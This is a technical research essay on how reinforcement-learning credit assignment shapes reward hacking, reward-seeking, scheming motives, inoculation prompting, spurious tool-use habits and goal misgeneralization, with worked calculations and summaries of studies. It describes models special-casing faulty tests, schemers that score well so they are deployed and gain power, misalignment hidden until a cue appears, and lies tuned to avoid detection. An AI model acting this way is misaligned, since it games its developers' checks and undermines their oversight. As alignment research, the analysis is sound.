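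Which exploits a monitor misses can matter more than how many it misses. Simulated monitors with random errors did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because a model can learn to produce whatever form of exploit a real monitor consistently overlooks. Finer credit would not help in that case, since the overlooked exploit still earns the full reward. Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance. In a medical chat task, however, a stronger judge and easier questions reduced agreement with patients' wrong guesses to the level of training without the loophole, with no measured loss of performance.

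There is some evidence that penalties change a broader disposition. Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, where cheating usually meant returning the answers to visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% as the penalty increased. The share was 3% before this training, so the penalty prevented much but not all of the spread. All these experiments change the reward or remove responses while keeping credit uniform within each response, so they are only indirect evidence about token-level blame.

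### Penalizing the tokens or the whole response

No one appears to have compared a penalty on the exploiting tokens with the same penalty on the whole response. *Steering RL Training* proposes the token-level penalty as future work. It suggests that response-wide penalties reduce coding skill because they also penalize code that isn't part of the exploit, but it expects token-level detectors to be hard to build for realistic exploits. Detectors that could show where to apply the penalty now exist. The one in *HACKTRACE* can score each token, but the penalty still applies to the whole response. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe to score whether each reasoning step is merely for show, then removes all credit from any response whose average score is too high.

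The closest parallel is work on invented facts. *BALTO* (2026) argues that when a few false tokens give a response a low score, the penalty also suppresses the true statements around them, and that this misplaced penalty can dominate the update. That argument describes a single response, however, and when similar true statements also appear in better responses, much of the penalty on them cancels out across the group.

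The remaining effect is noise, which grows with the penalty when the penalty applies to the whole response. In the coding example, the filler phrase's update has a standard deviation of 0.088 without a penalty. If a perfect detector subtracts 4 from the reward of every exploiting response, the standard deviation rises to about 0.198. Applying the same penalty only to the exploiting token leaves it at 0.088. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would hide the increase but also shrink the signal from honest successes by more than half. Aiming the penalty at the exploiting token should therefore help most when the penalty is large, which is also when penalties suppress exploits best.

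But penalizing only the exploiting token can leave the cause of the exploit unchanged. Suppose the model writes "this is too hard to solve properly" half the time. It exploits 18% of the time after writing this and 2% of the time otherwise, and honest attempts still pass 40% of the time.

| Penalty of 1 for each exploit | Expected update to the remark | Expected update to the exploit after the remark |
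|---|---|---|
| None | +0.024 | +0.089 |
| On the exploiting token only | +0.024 | −0.059 |
| On the whole response | −0.016 | −0.059 |

If the penalty falls only on the exploiting token, training discourages the exploit but keeps encouraging the reasoning that leads to it until the exploit becomes rare. A response-wide penalty discourages both. Exact credit computed from the penalized reward would also discourage both, with less noise, because it penalizes each token according to how much that token raises the chance of a penalty. An experiment should therefore compare all three methods, using the same detector and penalty size, and track both the exploit and the reasoning before it.

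## Correct answers, suspect reasoning and reward-seeking

A penalty can stop an exploit without removing the reasoning that led to it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested a more extreme case by training a model only on honest answers, some of which followed reasoning that focused on how to pass the tests. After this training, the model cheated more often than before.

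### Honest answers from a prompt that encouraged cheating

Each task asked GPT-4o-mini to write a short function and showed it some tests, one of which was wrong. A correct function fails that test. To pass every test, the model has to add a special case that returns the wrong value for one particular input. The experiment had four steps:

1. Generate responses with a system prompt that tells the model to pass the tests, by special-casing if necessary, or go unrewarded. Under this prompt, the model special-cased 28% of the time.
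2. Sample ten responses per problem, choose honest ones, and remove any remaining hacks with a language-model judge and a manual check. This left 146 responses.
3. Train one copy of the model on these responses with the encouraging prompt still in place, and another copy with the encouragement removed.
4. Test both copies on new problems of the same kind.

The copy that kept the encouraging prompt hacked less than before training. The other copy hacked more, even though it had trained on the same honest responses. Azarbal and colleagues then trained three more OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses.

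| Model | Hacking after training without the encouragement | Compared with training that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose (largest effect) | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Rose | Higher |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |
| GPT-4.1 | Fell from a high starting rate | Higher |

The model mentioned the tests in its reasoning in half of the training responses, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that a test was wrong in 20%. In one response, it saw that a test gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. It considered adding a condition to satisfy the faulty tests, but then wrote a correct function. However, seven of ten responses that Azarbal drew at random looked innocent.

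The reasoning may not be the whole explanation. In subliminal learning, a model can sometimes pick up another model's traits from text that shows no obvious sign of them. This works mainly between copies of the same base model, which may explain why GPT-4o-mini changed most. The other three models also changed, which suggests that subliminal learning was not the only cause.

Another possible explanation is that the filter may have missed some hacks. Azarbal found and removed two or three that the judge had missed, so a few others could have remained. One or two hacks among 146 responses would be about 1%, and in experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, a model trained on data with about 1% cheating solutions went on to cheat heavily during reinforcement learning. But the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge, because the model picked either an honest function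 or a special-cased one.

### Why removing the encouragement mattered

This experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which makes given responses more probable without scoring them, so every token in effect gets a credit of +1. It did not compare credit rules, so it is only indirect evidence about precise credit. But it shows how uniform positive credit can turn incidental reasoning into a habit.

Suppose a choice appears in a fraction $q$ of the training responses, and the model makes that choice with probability $p$ under the training prompt. With the slopes from the earlier calculation, the expected update to the choice's logit is

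$$q(1-p)-(1-q)p=q-p$$

If the training responses are unfiltered samples from the same model under the same prompt, $q$ equals $p$ and training doesn't change the choice's probability on average. Changing the prompt breaks this equality.

Invented numbers that fit the reported ones can illustrate the effect. Suppose that under the encouraging prompt the model mentions the tests in 60% of its responses, and answers honestly in 60% of those and 90% of the others. It then hacks in 28% of its responses, and half of its honest responses mention the tests. Suppose that without the encouragement it mentions the tests in only 20% of its responses.

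| Training | Expected update to mentioning the tests |
|---|---|
| Honest responses, encouragement kept | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.10 |
| Honest responses, encouragement removed | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.30 |
| All responses, encouragement removed, uniform credit for honesty | −0.072 |
| All responses, encouragement removed, exact credit for honesty | −0.072 |

The last two rows use a reward of 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a hack, minus the average reward of 0.72. Mentioning the tests makes an honest answer less likely, so both credit rules discourage mentioning them, even with the changed prompt. Under these assumptions, the habit of mentioning the tests grows because training leaves out the hacks and gives every remaining token positive credit. Uniform credit would have been precise enough to prevent this if the hacks had stayed in the data with negative credit.

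Training on honest answers also helps by teaching the model not to hack after it has mentioned the tests. Whether hacking rises or falls overall depends on how the model behaved at the start, as one reader of the post suggested. Suppose a model hacks in 40% of the responses that mention the tests and 5% of the others, and that training lowers these rates to 30% and 4% but leaves the model mentioning the tests in half of its responses. If it mentioned them in 20% of responses before training, its overall hacking rate would rise from 12% to 17%. If it already mentioned them in half, the rate would fall from 22.5% to 17%. This may be why hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in the two GPT-4.1 models.

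Several readers asked for a version of the experiment that trained only on the answers. One also suggested keeping the reasoning in the data but masking its tokens so that they didn't affect the update. Masking would test token-level credit most directly, because it would set the reasoning's credit to zero without changing the data. That reader guessed that most of the increase in hacking would disappear if the model trained on answers alone, and Azarbal agreed that the comparison would be informative. If the increase remained, the honest code itself would have to be passing on the tendency to hack.

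Even then, the experiment would show a change in hacking, which need not involve reward-seeking. Azarbal and colleagues also think their mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking could make it hack more, however well the developer detects hacks.

### Written reasoning and internal computation

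Turner took the result as support for his 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. According to the essay, reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, and the trained system need not seek reward. If a robot gets a reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its routines for recognizing trash and picking it up. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot already has them and they help produce the action.

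The essay also answers the argument that training must create reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people do not make that their main aim.

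On this view, a developer should care about how a model reached a good answer as well as the answer itself. In the perfect-labels experiment, every answer was honest, but some followed thoughts about passing tests, and training strengthened those thoughts too.

One reader objected that this combines two claims. The experiment supports the claim that a model's written reasoning affects how it generalizes, but it did not test the second claim, that the internal computation behind the written tokens does too. An update changes the parameters in whatever way most easily makes the same tokens more likely, which may strengthen a different computation from the one that produced them. The reader still thought the second claim was largely true, but less certain than the first.

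A model can reach the token "10" in the shirt problem by calculating or by recalling a pattern, and these two routes show how one of the two claims can be true without the other. Suppose each route's contribution to the token's logit is a weight times the route's activity. A gradient step increases each weight in proportion to its route's activity, here by 0.1 times that activity.

| Route | Weight | Activity | Contribution before | Increase in contribution |
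|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Recall of a pattern | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

The calculation supplied three-quarters of the support for the token but gets only a fifth of the increase. As before, changing the token's credit would multiply both increases by the same factor.

Turner had already accepted part of this point. The essay originally stated that policy gradients reinforce the computations that precede a reward. In November 2022, Turner added a note that this is not true in general and changed the text to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

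There are still reasons to expect existing computations to benefit. The essay suggests that learning is easier when it builds on concepts a system already has, as when someone who runs from wolves learns to run from bears too. In a network with several layers, the gradient for a weight in one layer depends on how strong the connections in the other layers are. Well-developed routes therefore often grow faster than undeveloped ones, though not always, as the table shows.

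### Different motives behind the same tokens

If several motives would lead a model to write the same tokens, rewarding those tokens might strengthen any of them. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, examine which motives training is likely to favor. They describe a model's behavior as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it favors cause training to strengthen it.

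In their main example, a coding agent's reward depends on how many tests it passes and on a score from a reward model. Three kinds of motive could earn the maximum:

- **Reward-seeking.** The model chooses whatever it expects to score well. Mallen and Shlegeris count this as a kind of *fitness-seeking*, which covers any pursuit of reward, deployment or something similarly close to being selected.
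- **Scheming.** The model has a long-term goal, such as producing as many paperclips as possible, and scores well so that developers will deploy it and it can gain the power to pursue that goal.
- **A mixture of narrower motives.** The model might want to pass tests when it writes code and to please the reader when it chats, without any goal that covers both.

A model that only wanted to write correct code would earn less than any of these, because it would fail the faulty tests.

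More precise token credit can't distinguish between the three motives. Exact credit depends on the text so far, the probabilities of the model's future tokens and the reward. If three models have different motives but the same token probabilities throughout training, each token's exact credit is the same in all three. Their updates may still differ, because the models produce those probabilities in different ways.

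The motives can lead to different behavior in other situations. Suppose developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful, and the model realizes that accepting could prevent its deployment. A reward-seeker would accept, while a schemer would probably refuse so that it could be deployed. The response of a model with mixed motives would depend on which motive the offer activated.

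All three motives can earn the maximum reward, so other influences must determine which one develops. Mallen and Shlegeris list several. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones. Many more long-term goals would lead to scheming than there are forms of reward-seeking. But a schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its goal, while a reward-seeker can skip that step. Narrow habits can be faster still. The part of a schemer that would stop cooperating under the right conditions might also weaken, because it never operates during training.

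Training may also end long before the model reaches the maximum reward, and early events can then matter a great deal. A model that gets caught and penalized for a crude hack might never try a subtler version that would have succeeded. Similarly, Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* finds that, in a simplified setting, strategies the model explores early can gain a lasting advantage. Precise credit could matter at this stage because different motives still produce different tokens. It would make the early advantage depend less on chance and more on which strategy earned more reward, whether or not that reward was deserved.

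An update that changes a model's behavior may leave its goals unchanged. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a well-intentioned model that loses reward because it didn't return a stored answer for a faulty test. Training might give it the goal of returning stored answers, or the belief that the developers want them. The rewarded tokens would be the same in both cases, but telling the model that the developers disapprove would stop the behavior only in the second.

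Scoring individual steps doesn't remove the ambiguity either. It can weaken motives that depend on the final outcome, but Mallen and Shlegeris point out that schemers remain as successful as before, since they will take whatever steps score well.

A credit rule could, however, favor one kind of fitness-seeker over another. *Fitness-Seekers* raises the possibility of a model that pursues credit for each action separately. Under exact credit, this model would make the same choices as one that pursued the final reward. Exact credit subtracts the same baseline from both options at a given point, so the option with higher credit also has higher expected reward.

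An inexact rule for assigning credit can make a model that pursues credit for each action behave differently from one that pursues the verdict. Under the selective rule that Rahman and colleagues tested, for example, a trivial step can earn more credit than a harder one without improving the verdict. The first model would write the trivial step, but the second would have no reason to. Redwood Research notes that limiting the size of each action's credit, as common training algorithms do, can also create slightly conflicting incentives for actions within one response.

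### How variety and speed could favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to ask when training would make explicit reasoning about reward common. Some responses include reasoning about how to earn reward, and the rest rely on skills specific to the task. If a fraction $p$ of responses are reward-seeking, the expected reward is

$$J=p\,s+(1-p)\,\ell$$

Here $s$ is the average reward of the reward-seeking responses and $\ell$ is the average reward of the others, which the essay calls the local skill. Following the gradient of $J$, the push on the logit of $p$ is

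$$p(1-p)(s-\ell)$$

This has the same form as the exploit's update in the coding example. But here both skills can improve, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it. The push on the local skill's logit is $(1-p)\,\ell(1-\ell)$.

Suppose the model starts with $p=0.01$, $s=0.7$ and $\ell=0.4$. Reward-seeking has a clear advantage, but the push toward it is only about 0.003, while the push on the local skill is about 0.24, or 80 times as large. The local skill catches up and removes the advantage before reward-seeking becomes noticeably more common. On a single task, reward-seeking spreads only if its initial advantage is large enough or if it improves much faster than the local skill.

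Training on many tasks changes this, because reasoning about a grader may be useful on all of them. Suppose half of each push toward reward-seeking carries over to every other task, while local skills don't carry over. With $N$ tasks, the push toward reward-seeking on each is multiplied by $1+0.5(N-1)$. It matches the push toward the local skill at 159 tasks, or at 1,599 if reward-seeking starts at 0.1% instead of 1%. Reward-seeking needs more tasks than this to take over, but that number also grows roughly tenfold with the lower starting rate.

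The main prediction of *Physics of RL* is that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to take over. Simulations with up to 10,000 tasks of varying similarity showed the same pattern. They assumed that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as the local skills did. *Reward is not the optimization target* had already noted that many tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward while each reinforced its own skill only narrowly. But it also noted that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities themselves.

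The model omits the credit rule because it follows average updates, which are the same under exact and uniform credit. Greater precision could therefore matter only through its effect on noise. With the starting values above, groups of eight and a reward of 0 or 1, the update to reward-seeking has a standard deviation of about 0.019 under uniform credit and 0.010 under exact credit. If these values stayed fixed, the accumulated signal would reach twice the accumulated noise after about 170 updates with uniform credit and about 50 with exact credit.

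That is a bigger improvement than in the coding example, where the exploit always passed. Here a reward-seeking response still fails 30% of the time, and exact credit assigns the luck of the outcome to later tokens. But exact credit would also remove noise from the steps that make up the local skill, so it might not favor reward-seeking over that skill. It also doesn't help the model find reward-seeking in the first place. If 1% of responses are reward-seeking, about 92% of groups of eight contain none.

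The calculation also assumes that the model writes down its reasoning about the grader. If it does, exact credit can reward the sentence where that reasoning begins as long as the reasoning improves the result. Once the model does equally well without the reasoning, the credit falls to zero, but the reasoning may remain as a habit. If the model considers the grader without writing about it, only its actions can receive credit, and a model that never considered the grader might have taken the same actions.

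A length penalty, which *Physics of RL* leaves out, would discourage the model from writing about the grader once doing so no longer improved the result. The model might then think about the grader less, or it might just stop writing those thoughts down.

The essay's simplified model assumes that improving local skills does not improve reward-seeking responses, although an AI that thinks about the grader would still use what it knows about the task. The essay acknowledges that relaxing this assumption would make reward-seeking more likely. One reader pointed out that the model should account for the effort of learning each skill, which would favor reward-seeking if it replaced many separate skills but not if it depended on them. Another noted that arithmetic also helps with many tasks without being reward-seeking, so training on varied tasks could encourage useful general skills as well.

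No one has yet tested these predictions on language models trained for the purpose. The essay proposes fine-tuning models so that reasoning about reward gives them a known advantage, then training them on one task or many and checking whether its equations fit the results. Running that experiment under two credit rules would give direct evidence on whether more precise credit speeds up reward-seeking.

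### Credit for thoughts instead of tokens

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might be built to work like the human brain, has a different view of how credit shapes motivation. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes an agent with two learning processes, one that learns how the world works and one that learns what to want. For example, finding out that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only what a person knows, but enjoying a new activity makes the person want to do it again.

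Such an agent judges a plan by how good it seems before carrying it out. Credit goes mainly to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives, and similar thoughts then seem more appealing. Two agents that took the same action for different reasons could therefore learn to want different things. Token-level credit in a language model offers no comparable way to distinguish those reasons.

More accurate learning of this kind is not always better, because an agent whose desires fit the reward more closely is more likely to exploit the reward's mistakes. If the reward depends on human approval, the agent may come to want approval obtained by threats. This resembles the concentration argument, applied to what the agent wants instead of what it writes. Stopping training early is also risky, because the agent's desires may then depend on accidents of its early experience or extend badly to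 new situations.

Byrnes doesn't have a general solution, but suggests that selectively blocking updates may help. People sometimes do this too. Someone who never tries cigarettes, for fear of addiction, avoids the experience that would have changed their desires. An AI that did the same could protect good motives from a flawed reward, but could also prevent training from correcting bad ones.

Which parts of the system receive credit also matters. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes imagines a man whose whole brain learns from a single signal. The man goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running toward him. An update that made this experience less likely could put him off camping, which seems reasonable. It could also teach him to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or make his visual system worse at recognizing spiders.

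Byrnes concludes that different parts of a system need different signals. In songbirds, the part of the brain that controls singing should learn from how good the song sounds, but the part that decides whether to practice should find practice more rewarding when the song is bad. Similarly, if an AI designs a solar panel and explains the design to people, the part that chooses the words should be rewarded only for clarity and honesty. Otherwise, it might learn to mislead people when that helps the project.

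Finer token credit doesn't provide this separation, because a token's credit affects the update to every parameter that influenced the token. Zhai and colleagues' method comes closer, since it can apply one reward to a model's plan and another to its report. But the same parameters produce both, so training one can still change the other.

Most rewards depend only on what the developer can observe. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that this effectively makes a penalty for lying a penalty for getting caught. Exact credit would not correct this. It would be negative for lies the developer is likely to detect and positive for lies that raise the reward and that the developer would miss, so it would teach the model to distinguish the two with less noise.

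Byrnes therefore favors rewards that depend partly on what the system is thinking, as human compassion and pride seem to. Such rewards are not automatically safe, and Byrnes thinks that one of them, curiosity, makes the problem worse. The proposal changes the reward, and it concerns a kind of AI that no one has built. It gives a reason to doubt that precision alone leads to good motives, but no evidence about how precise credit affects language models.

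### Telling the model that exploits are acceptable

Developers can also change how a model generalizes without altering the reward or the credit rule. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behavior, then leaves it out when people use the model. Normally, a reward hack earns reward while going against what the developer asked for, so training works against the motive to follow instructions. Mallen and Shlegeris explain that when the instructions allow the hack, a model that follows instructions can earn the full reward, so training is more likely to preserve that motive.

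Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) reports that models that learned to hack coding tasks also became misaligned in other ways. When the training prompt described hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked and earned reward for it, but showed much less of the wider misalignment.

This evidence about credit is indirect because the experiment varied the prompt, but it shows that the same rewarded behavior can lead to different dispositions depending on what the model has been told. Exact credit would not capture this difference, because a hack that raises the chance of reward by the same amount gets the same credit whether or not the prompt permits it.

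In the perfect-labels experiment, Azarbal and colleagues did roughly the reverse of inoculation. They generated the responses with a prompt that encouraged hacking, then removed that prompt for training, so the model learned to think about passing tests even when the prompt didn't encourage hacking. The formula $q-p$ gives one reason keeping a permissive prompt can help in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose every training response contains a hack, and the model would hack 80% of the time with permission but only 10% without it. The push toward hacking, $q-p$, is then 0.2 with permission in the prompt and 0.9 without it. This explanation does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where the model samples and trains under the same prompt.

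Inoculation may also conceal some of the misalignment instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment until a prompt contains the right cue. In February 2026, Riché and nielsrolf similarly criticized studies of inoculation because they can fail to distinguish a real reduction in a trait from a model learning to show it only under certain conditions. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model of this kind, which Anthropic's researchers found was motivated to hack when writing code but behaved well in ordinary chat.

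## Misleading cues and goal misgeneralization

A model can also learn to take an action in response to a cue in the prompt that merely accompanies the tasks where that action earns reward. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this effect on purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and half were math problems from the DeepMath dataset, which usually call for running Python code. The model could use either tool, and a correct final answer earned a reward of 1.

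In the main runs, every factual question carried a cue that had no bearing on whether the question needed a search. Each run used one of three cues: an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags, the word "[REFERENCE]", or a line that looked like a label from a web index. After 30 updates, Yang and colleagues gave the model mathematics problems with and without the cue and counted how often it searched the web.

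| Cue in training | DeepMath: with cue | DeepMath: without | Grade-school problems: with cue | Grade-school problems: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Web-index label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

A model trained on the same questions without cues searched on at most 3.9% of these problems, even when the test included the cue. The needless searches did not always lower accuracy much. With the web-index label, the model searched on 40% of the grade-school problems and still got 83.0% right, compared with 84.4% without the label, so a developer who looked only at final answers could easily miss the habit.

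In the reverse arrangement, Yang and colleagues put code-like cues, such as a Python notebook header, on the mathematics half, and the model did not start running needless code on factual questions. They think this is because it never got better at the mathematics. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. The role of competence is less certain than the role of meaning. In every run the model learned to use search but not Python, so some other difference between the tools could explain the result. Each condition also had only one training run.

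### How strong the correlation must be

Yang and colleagues then also put the answer-tag cue on some mathematics problems, so the cue no longer guaranteed that a question was factual. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on mathematics problems.

| Share of training questions with the cue that were factual | DeepMath | Grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
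| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The habit appeared at 80% and above and largely vanished at 70% and below. This suggests a threshold, but Yang and colleagues tested only one cue and leave open whether the threshold holds for others.

They also tried subtracting 0.5 from a response's reward for each unnecessary tool call. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without each call. With this penalty, the trained model searched on at most 0.3% of mathematics problems, with or without the cue. For all three cues, its accuracy on problems with the cue was also higher than without the penalty.

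The reason the penalty worked is less clear. The cue never appeared on a mathematics problem in the main training runs, so a model that searched whenever it saw the cue would have searched only on factual questions. If the judge had approved all of those searches, the penalty would not have discouraged following the cue. The judge probably rejected some of them, for instance on questions that a competent model could answer from memory, so searching whenever the cue appeared would not always have been rewarded. The penalty may also have discouraged searching in general. The results with the penalty cover only mathematics, so they don't show whether the model still searched when a factual question required it.

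All of these runs gave every token in a response the same credit and varied the data or the reward, so they are indirect evidence about the effects of finer credit.

### Crediting an action and crediting the reason for it

Suppose one model searches when the cue is present and another searches when the question requires it. Each searches 90% of the time when its condition holds and 10% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that searching raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 80% on a factual question, but lowers it from 50% to 40% on a mathematics problem, where it is a distraction.

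| Question | Model that follows the cue | Model that follows the need | Exact credit for searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: factual, with cue | Searches 90% | Searches 90% | +0.06 for both |
| Training: mathematics, no cue | Searches 10% | Searches 10% | −0.09 for both |
| New: mathematics, with cue | Searches 90% | Searches 10% | None, since training is over |

The credit for not searching is also the same for both models, at −0.54 on the factual question and +0.01 on the mathematics problem. Exact credit correctly singles out the search as the decisive action, but it is a single number for that action in a context that contains both the cue and the need. No credit rule can assign credit to the cue, because the cue is part of the prompt and the model did not choose it. GRPO's comparison within a group doesn't help either, since all eight responses answer the same prompt. As with the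 different motives in the previous section, the same credit strengthens whichever computation led to the action.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer a simple model of how a reward is shared between features that always occur together. They trained small agents to find an object of a certain shape and color in a maze, such as a red cross, and then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first in new mazes. They predict these choices from a short list of numbers $w$, which training changes in the direction

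$$\Delta w\propto a\,S^{\top}\phi$$

Here $\phi$ lists the features of the rewarded object, $S$ describes how salient each feature is to the network, and $a$ is a single number that depends on how much the agent already values the object. Each update changes the values of all the rewarded object's features together, in fixed proportions. For example, if shape has a salience of 1 and color a salience of 0.5, with no overlap between them, an agent trained from zero on red crosses ends up valuing "cross" four times as much as "red". The twofold difference in salience becomes fourfold because salience affects both learning and choosing.

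This model describes the agents' choices and leaves out their millions of parameters, but it predicted the preferences of agents whose training histories Brown and Young had not used to fit it. More precise credit could make $a$ in this model less noisy without changing the proportions. The model may also explain why the search-like cues had more effect than the code-like ones in the tool experiment, since a search-like cue is likely to be more salient to a network deciding whether to search.

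### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers demonstrated the same ambiguity in video games before they studied it in language models. The coin experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the game, CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels, so they could not memorize a route.

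Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. An agent can collect many coins by accident because they lie in its path, and the small difference may just reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

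The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, and rarer still when they did this in more of them. The reward was correct throughout these experiments, and only the levels changed.

In another of their tests, the reward in a maze was a yellow diagonal line. When later offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so color counted for more than shape. Brown and Young usually found the opposite in their mazes. Both teams used the same algorithm to train convolutional networks, a type commonly used for images. The preferred feature therefore seems to depend on details of the network and the images, and a more precise estimate of each step's value would not change those details.

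### A critic with its own wrong goal

That algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a critic to estimate credit. To examine what the CoinRun critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues gave it 950 images from different points in the levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The agent also differed from its critic, having learned to move right while the critic learned to value the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the critic's prediction was highest just before it, but the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

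How far such an error affects credit depends on a setting called $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. When the only reward $R$ comes at the end, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, write the estimated credit for action $t$ as

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{\ell=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{\ell}\big(\hat V_{t+\ell+1}-\hat V_{t+\ell}\big)+\lambda^{T-t}\big(R-\hat V_T\big)$$

where $\hat V_t$ is the critic's prediction just before action $t$, and $T$ is the last action. With $\lambda=0$, every action except the last gets only the change in the critic's prediction. With $\lambda=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $R-\hat V_t$, so the critic serves only as a baseline. Langosco and colleagues used 0.95.

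Suppose a training level has its coin halfway along. The agent has a 60% chance of getting the coin as it approaches and no chance once it has run past, so the exact credit for running past is −0.6. A critic that assigns high value to the wall might predict 0.6 at the coin and raise its prediction steadily to 0.9 over the next 50 steps, until the level ends at the wall without a reward.

| $\lambda$ | Estimated credit for running past the coin |
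|---|---|
| 0 | +0.006 |
| 0.95 | +0.04 |
| 1 | −0.60 |

At 0.95, the rising predictions on the way to the wall outweigh the missing reward, which is too far away to count for much, so training would reinforce running past the coin. This happens only in levels that separate the coin from the wall. When the two are together, the critic's predictions can be accurate and the credit correct, even if the predictions depend on the wall instead of the coin. The error therefore appears when a developer adds levels that separate them to correct the agent. But the critic also learns from those levels, and the error can't have been a lasting obstacle in CoinRun, where the agent improved greatly when they made up 2% of training levels.

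More basically, critics for language models do little better than guessing, as *VinePPO* also found. Wang and colleagues tested how often a standard PPO critic correctly identified whether the chance of a right answer rose or fell between two points in a response. Its accuracy was 50.34% at the start of training and 45.91% at the end. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters made errors of similar size, so using larger critics is not an easy solution.

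Shan and colleagues nevertheless consider critics safer than judges that score individual steps, because using a prediction as a baseline doesn't change the average objective. That is true when $\lambda=1$, as in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, but not when credit is the difference between two predictions, as in the earlier calculation where the critic overrated a filler phrase.

### Where finer credit could help

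Some habits consist of separate tokens. Suppose the cue leads a model to write "I should consult a reference" before a search it would have made anyway, or to search a second time after finding the answer. If neither habit changes the chance of success, exact credit neither reinforces nor discourages them, whereas under uniform credit their frequency can drift.

Two recent methods apply this idea to tools. In *TACO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask the model for its answer before and after a tool call and credit the call with the difference in reward, which is zero if the call changed nothing. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) split a response into segments at the points where the model calls a tool, reads the result or gives its answer. A critic predicts success at each boundary, and every token in a segment gets the change in that prediction as credit, so the tokens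 in a needless search get roughly zero.

On questions that the 7-billion-parameter model could answer from memory, Kumar and colleagues' version used tools 53% less often than a version trained with a token-level critic, and it was 9.8 points more accurate. Both versions learned from final answers alone. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit, because Kumar and colleagues also had their model replace raw search results with its own summary. It also doesn't favor assigning credit as finely as possible, because the token-level critic estimated a value for every token, while their method needed only a few estimates per response, at points where the text had changed a lot.

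Neither method solves the problem shown in the table of two models. On every training question with the cue, the search turns a likely wrong answer into a likely right one, so it receives positive credit whether the model was responding to the cue or to the need for a search. A critic could even learn to use the cue, since it would help predict when a search will improve the answer.

Precision should help more when the training data contain exceptions. Suppose the model searches half the time on a mathematics problem that contains the cue. With the figures used above, searching lowers the chance of success by 0.1, and the expected update to the search's logit is −0.025 under both credit rules. Under uniform credit, the average update from eight responses has a standard deviation of about 0.088, so the accumulated signal takes 49 updates to reach twice the accumulated noise. Under exact credit,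 every response gives an update of exactly −0.025, so the first update already lowers the logit. If searching did no harm, however, exact credit would leave the habit in place.

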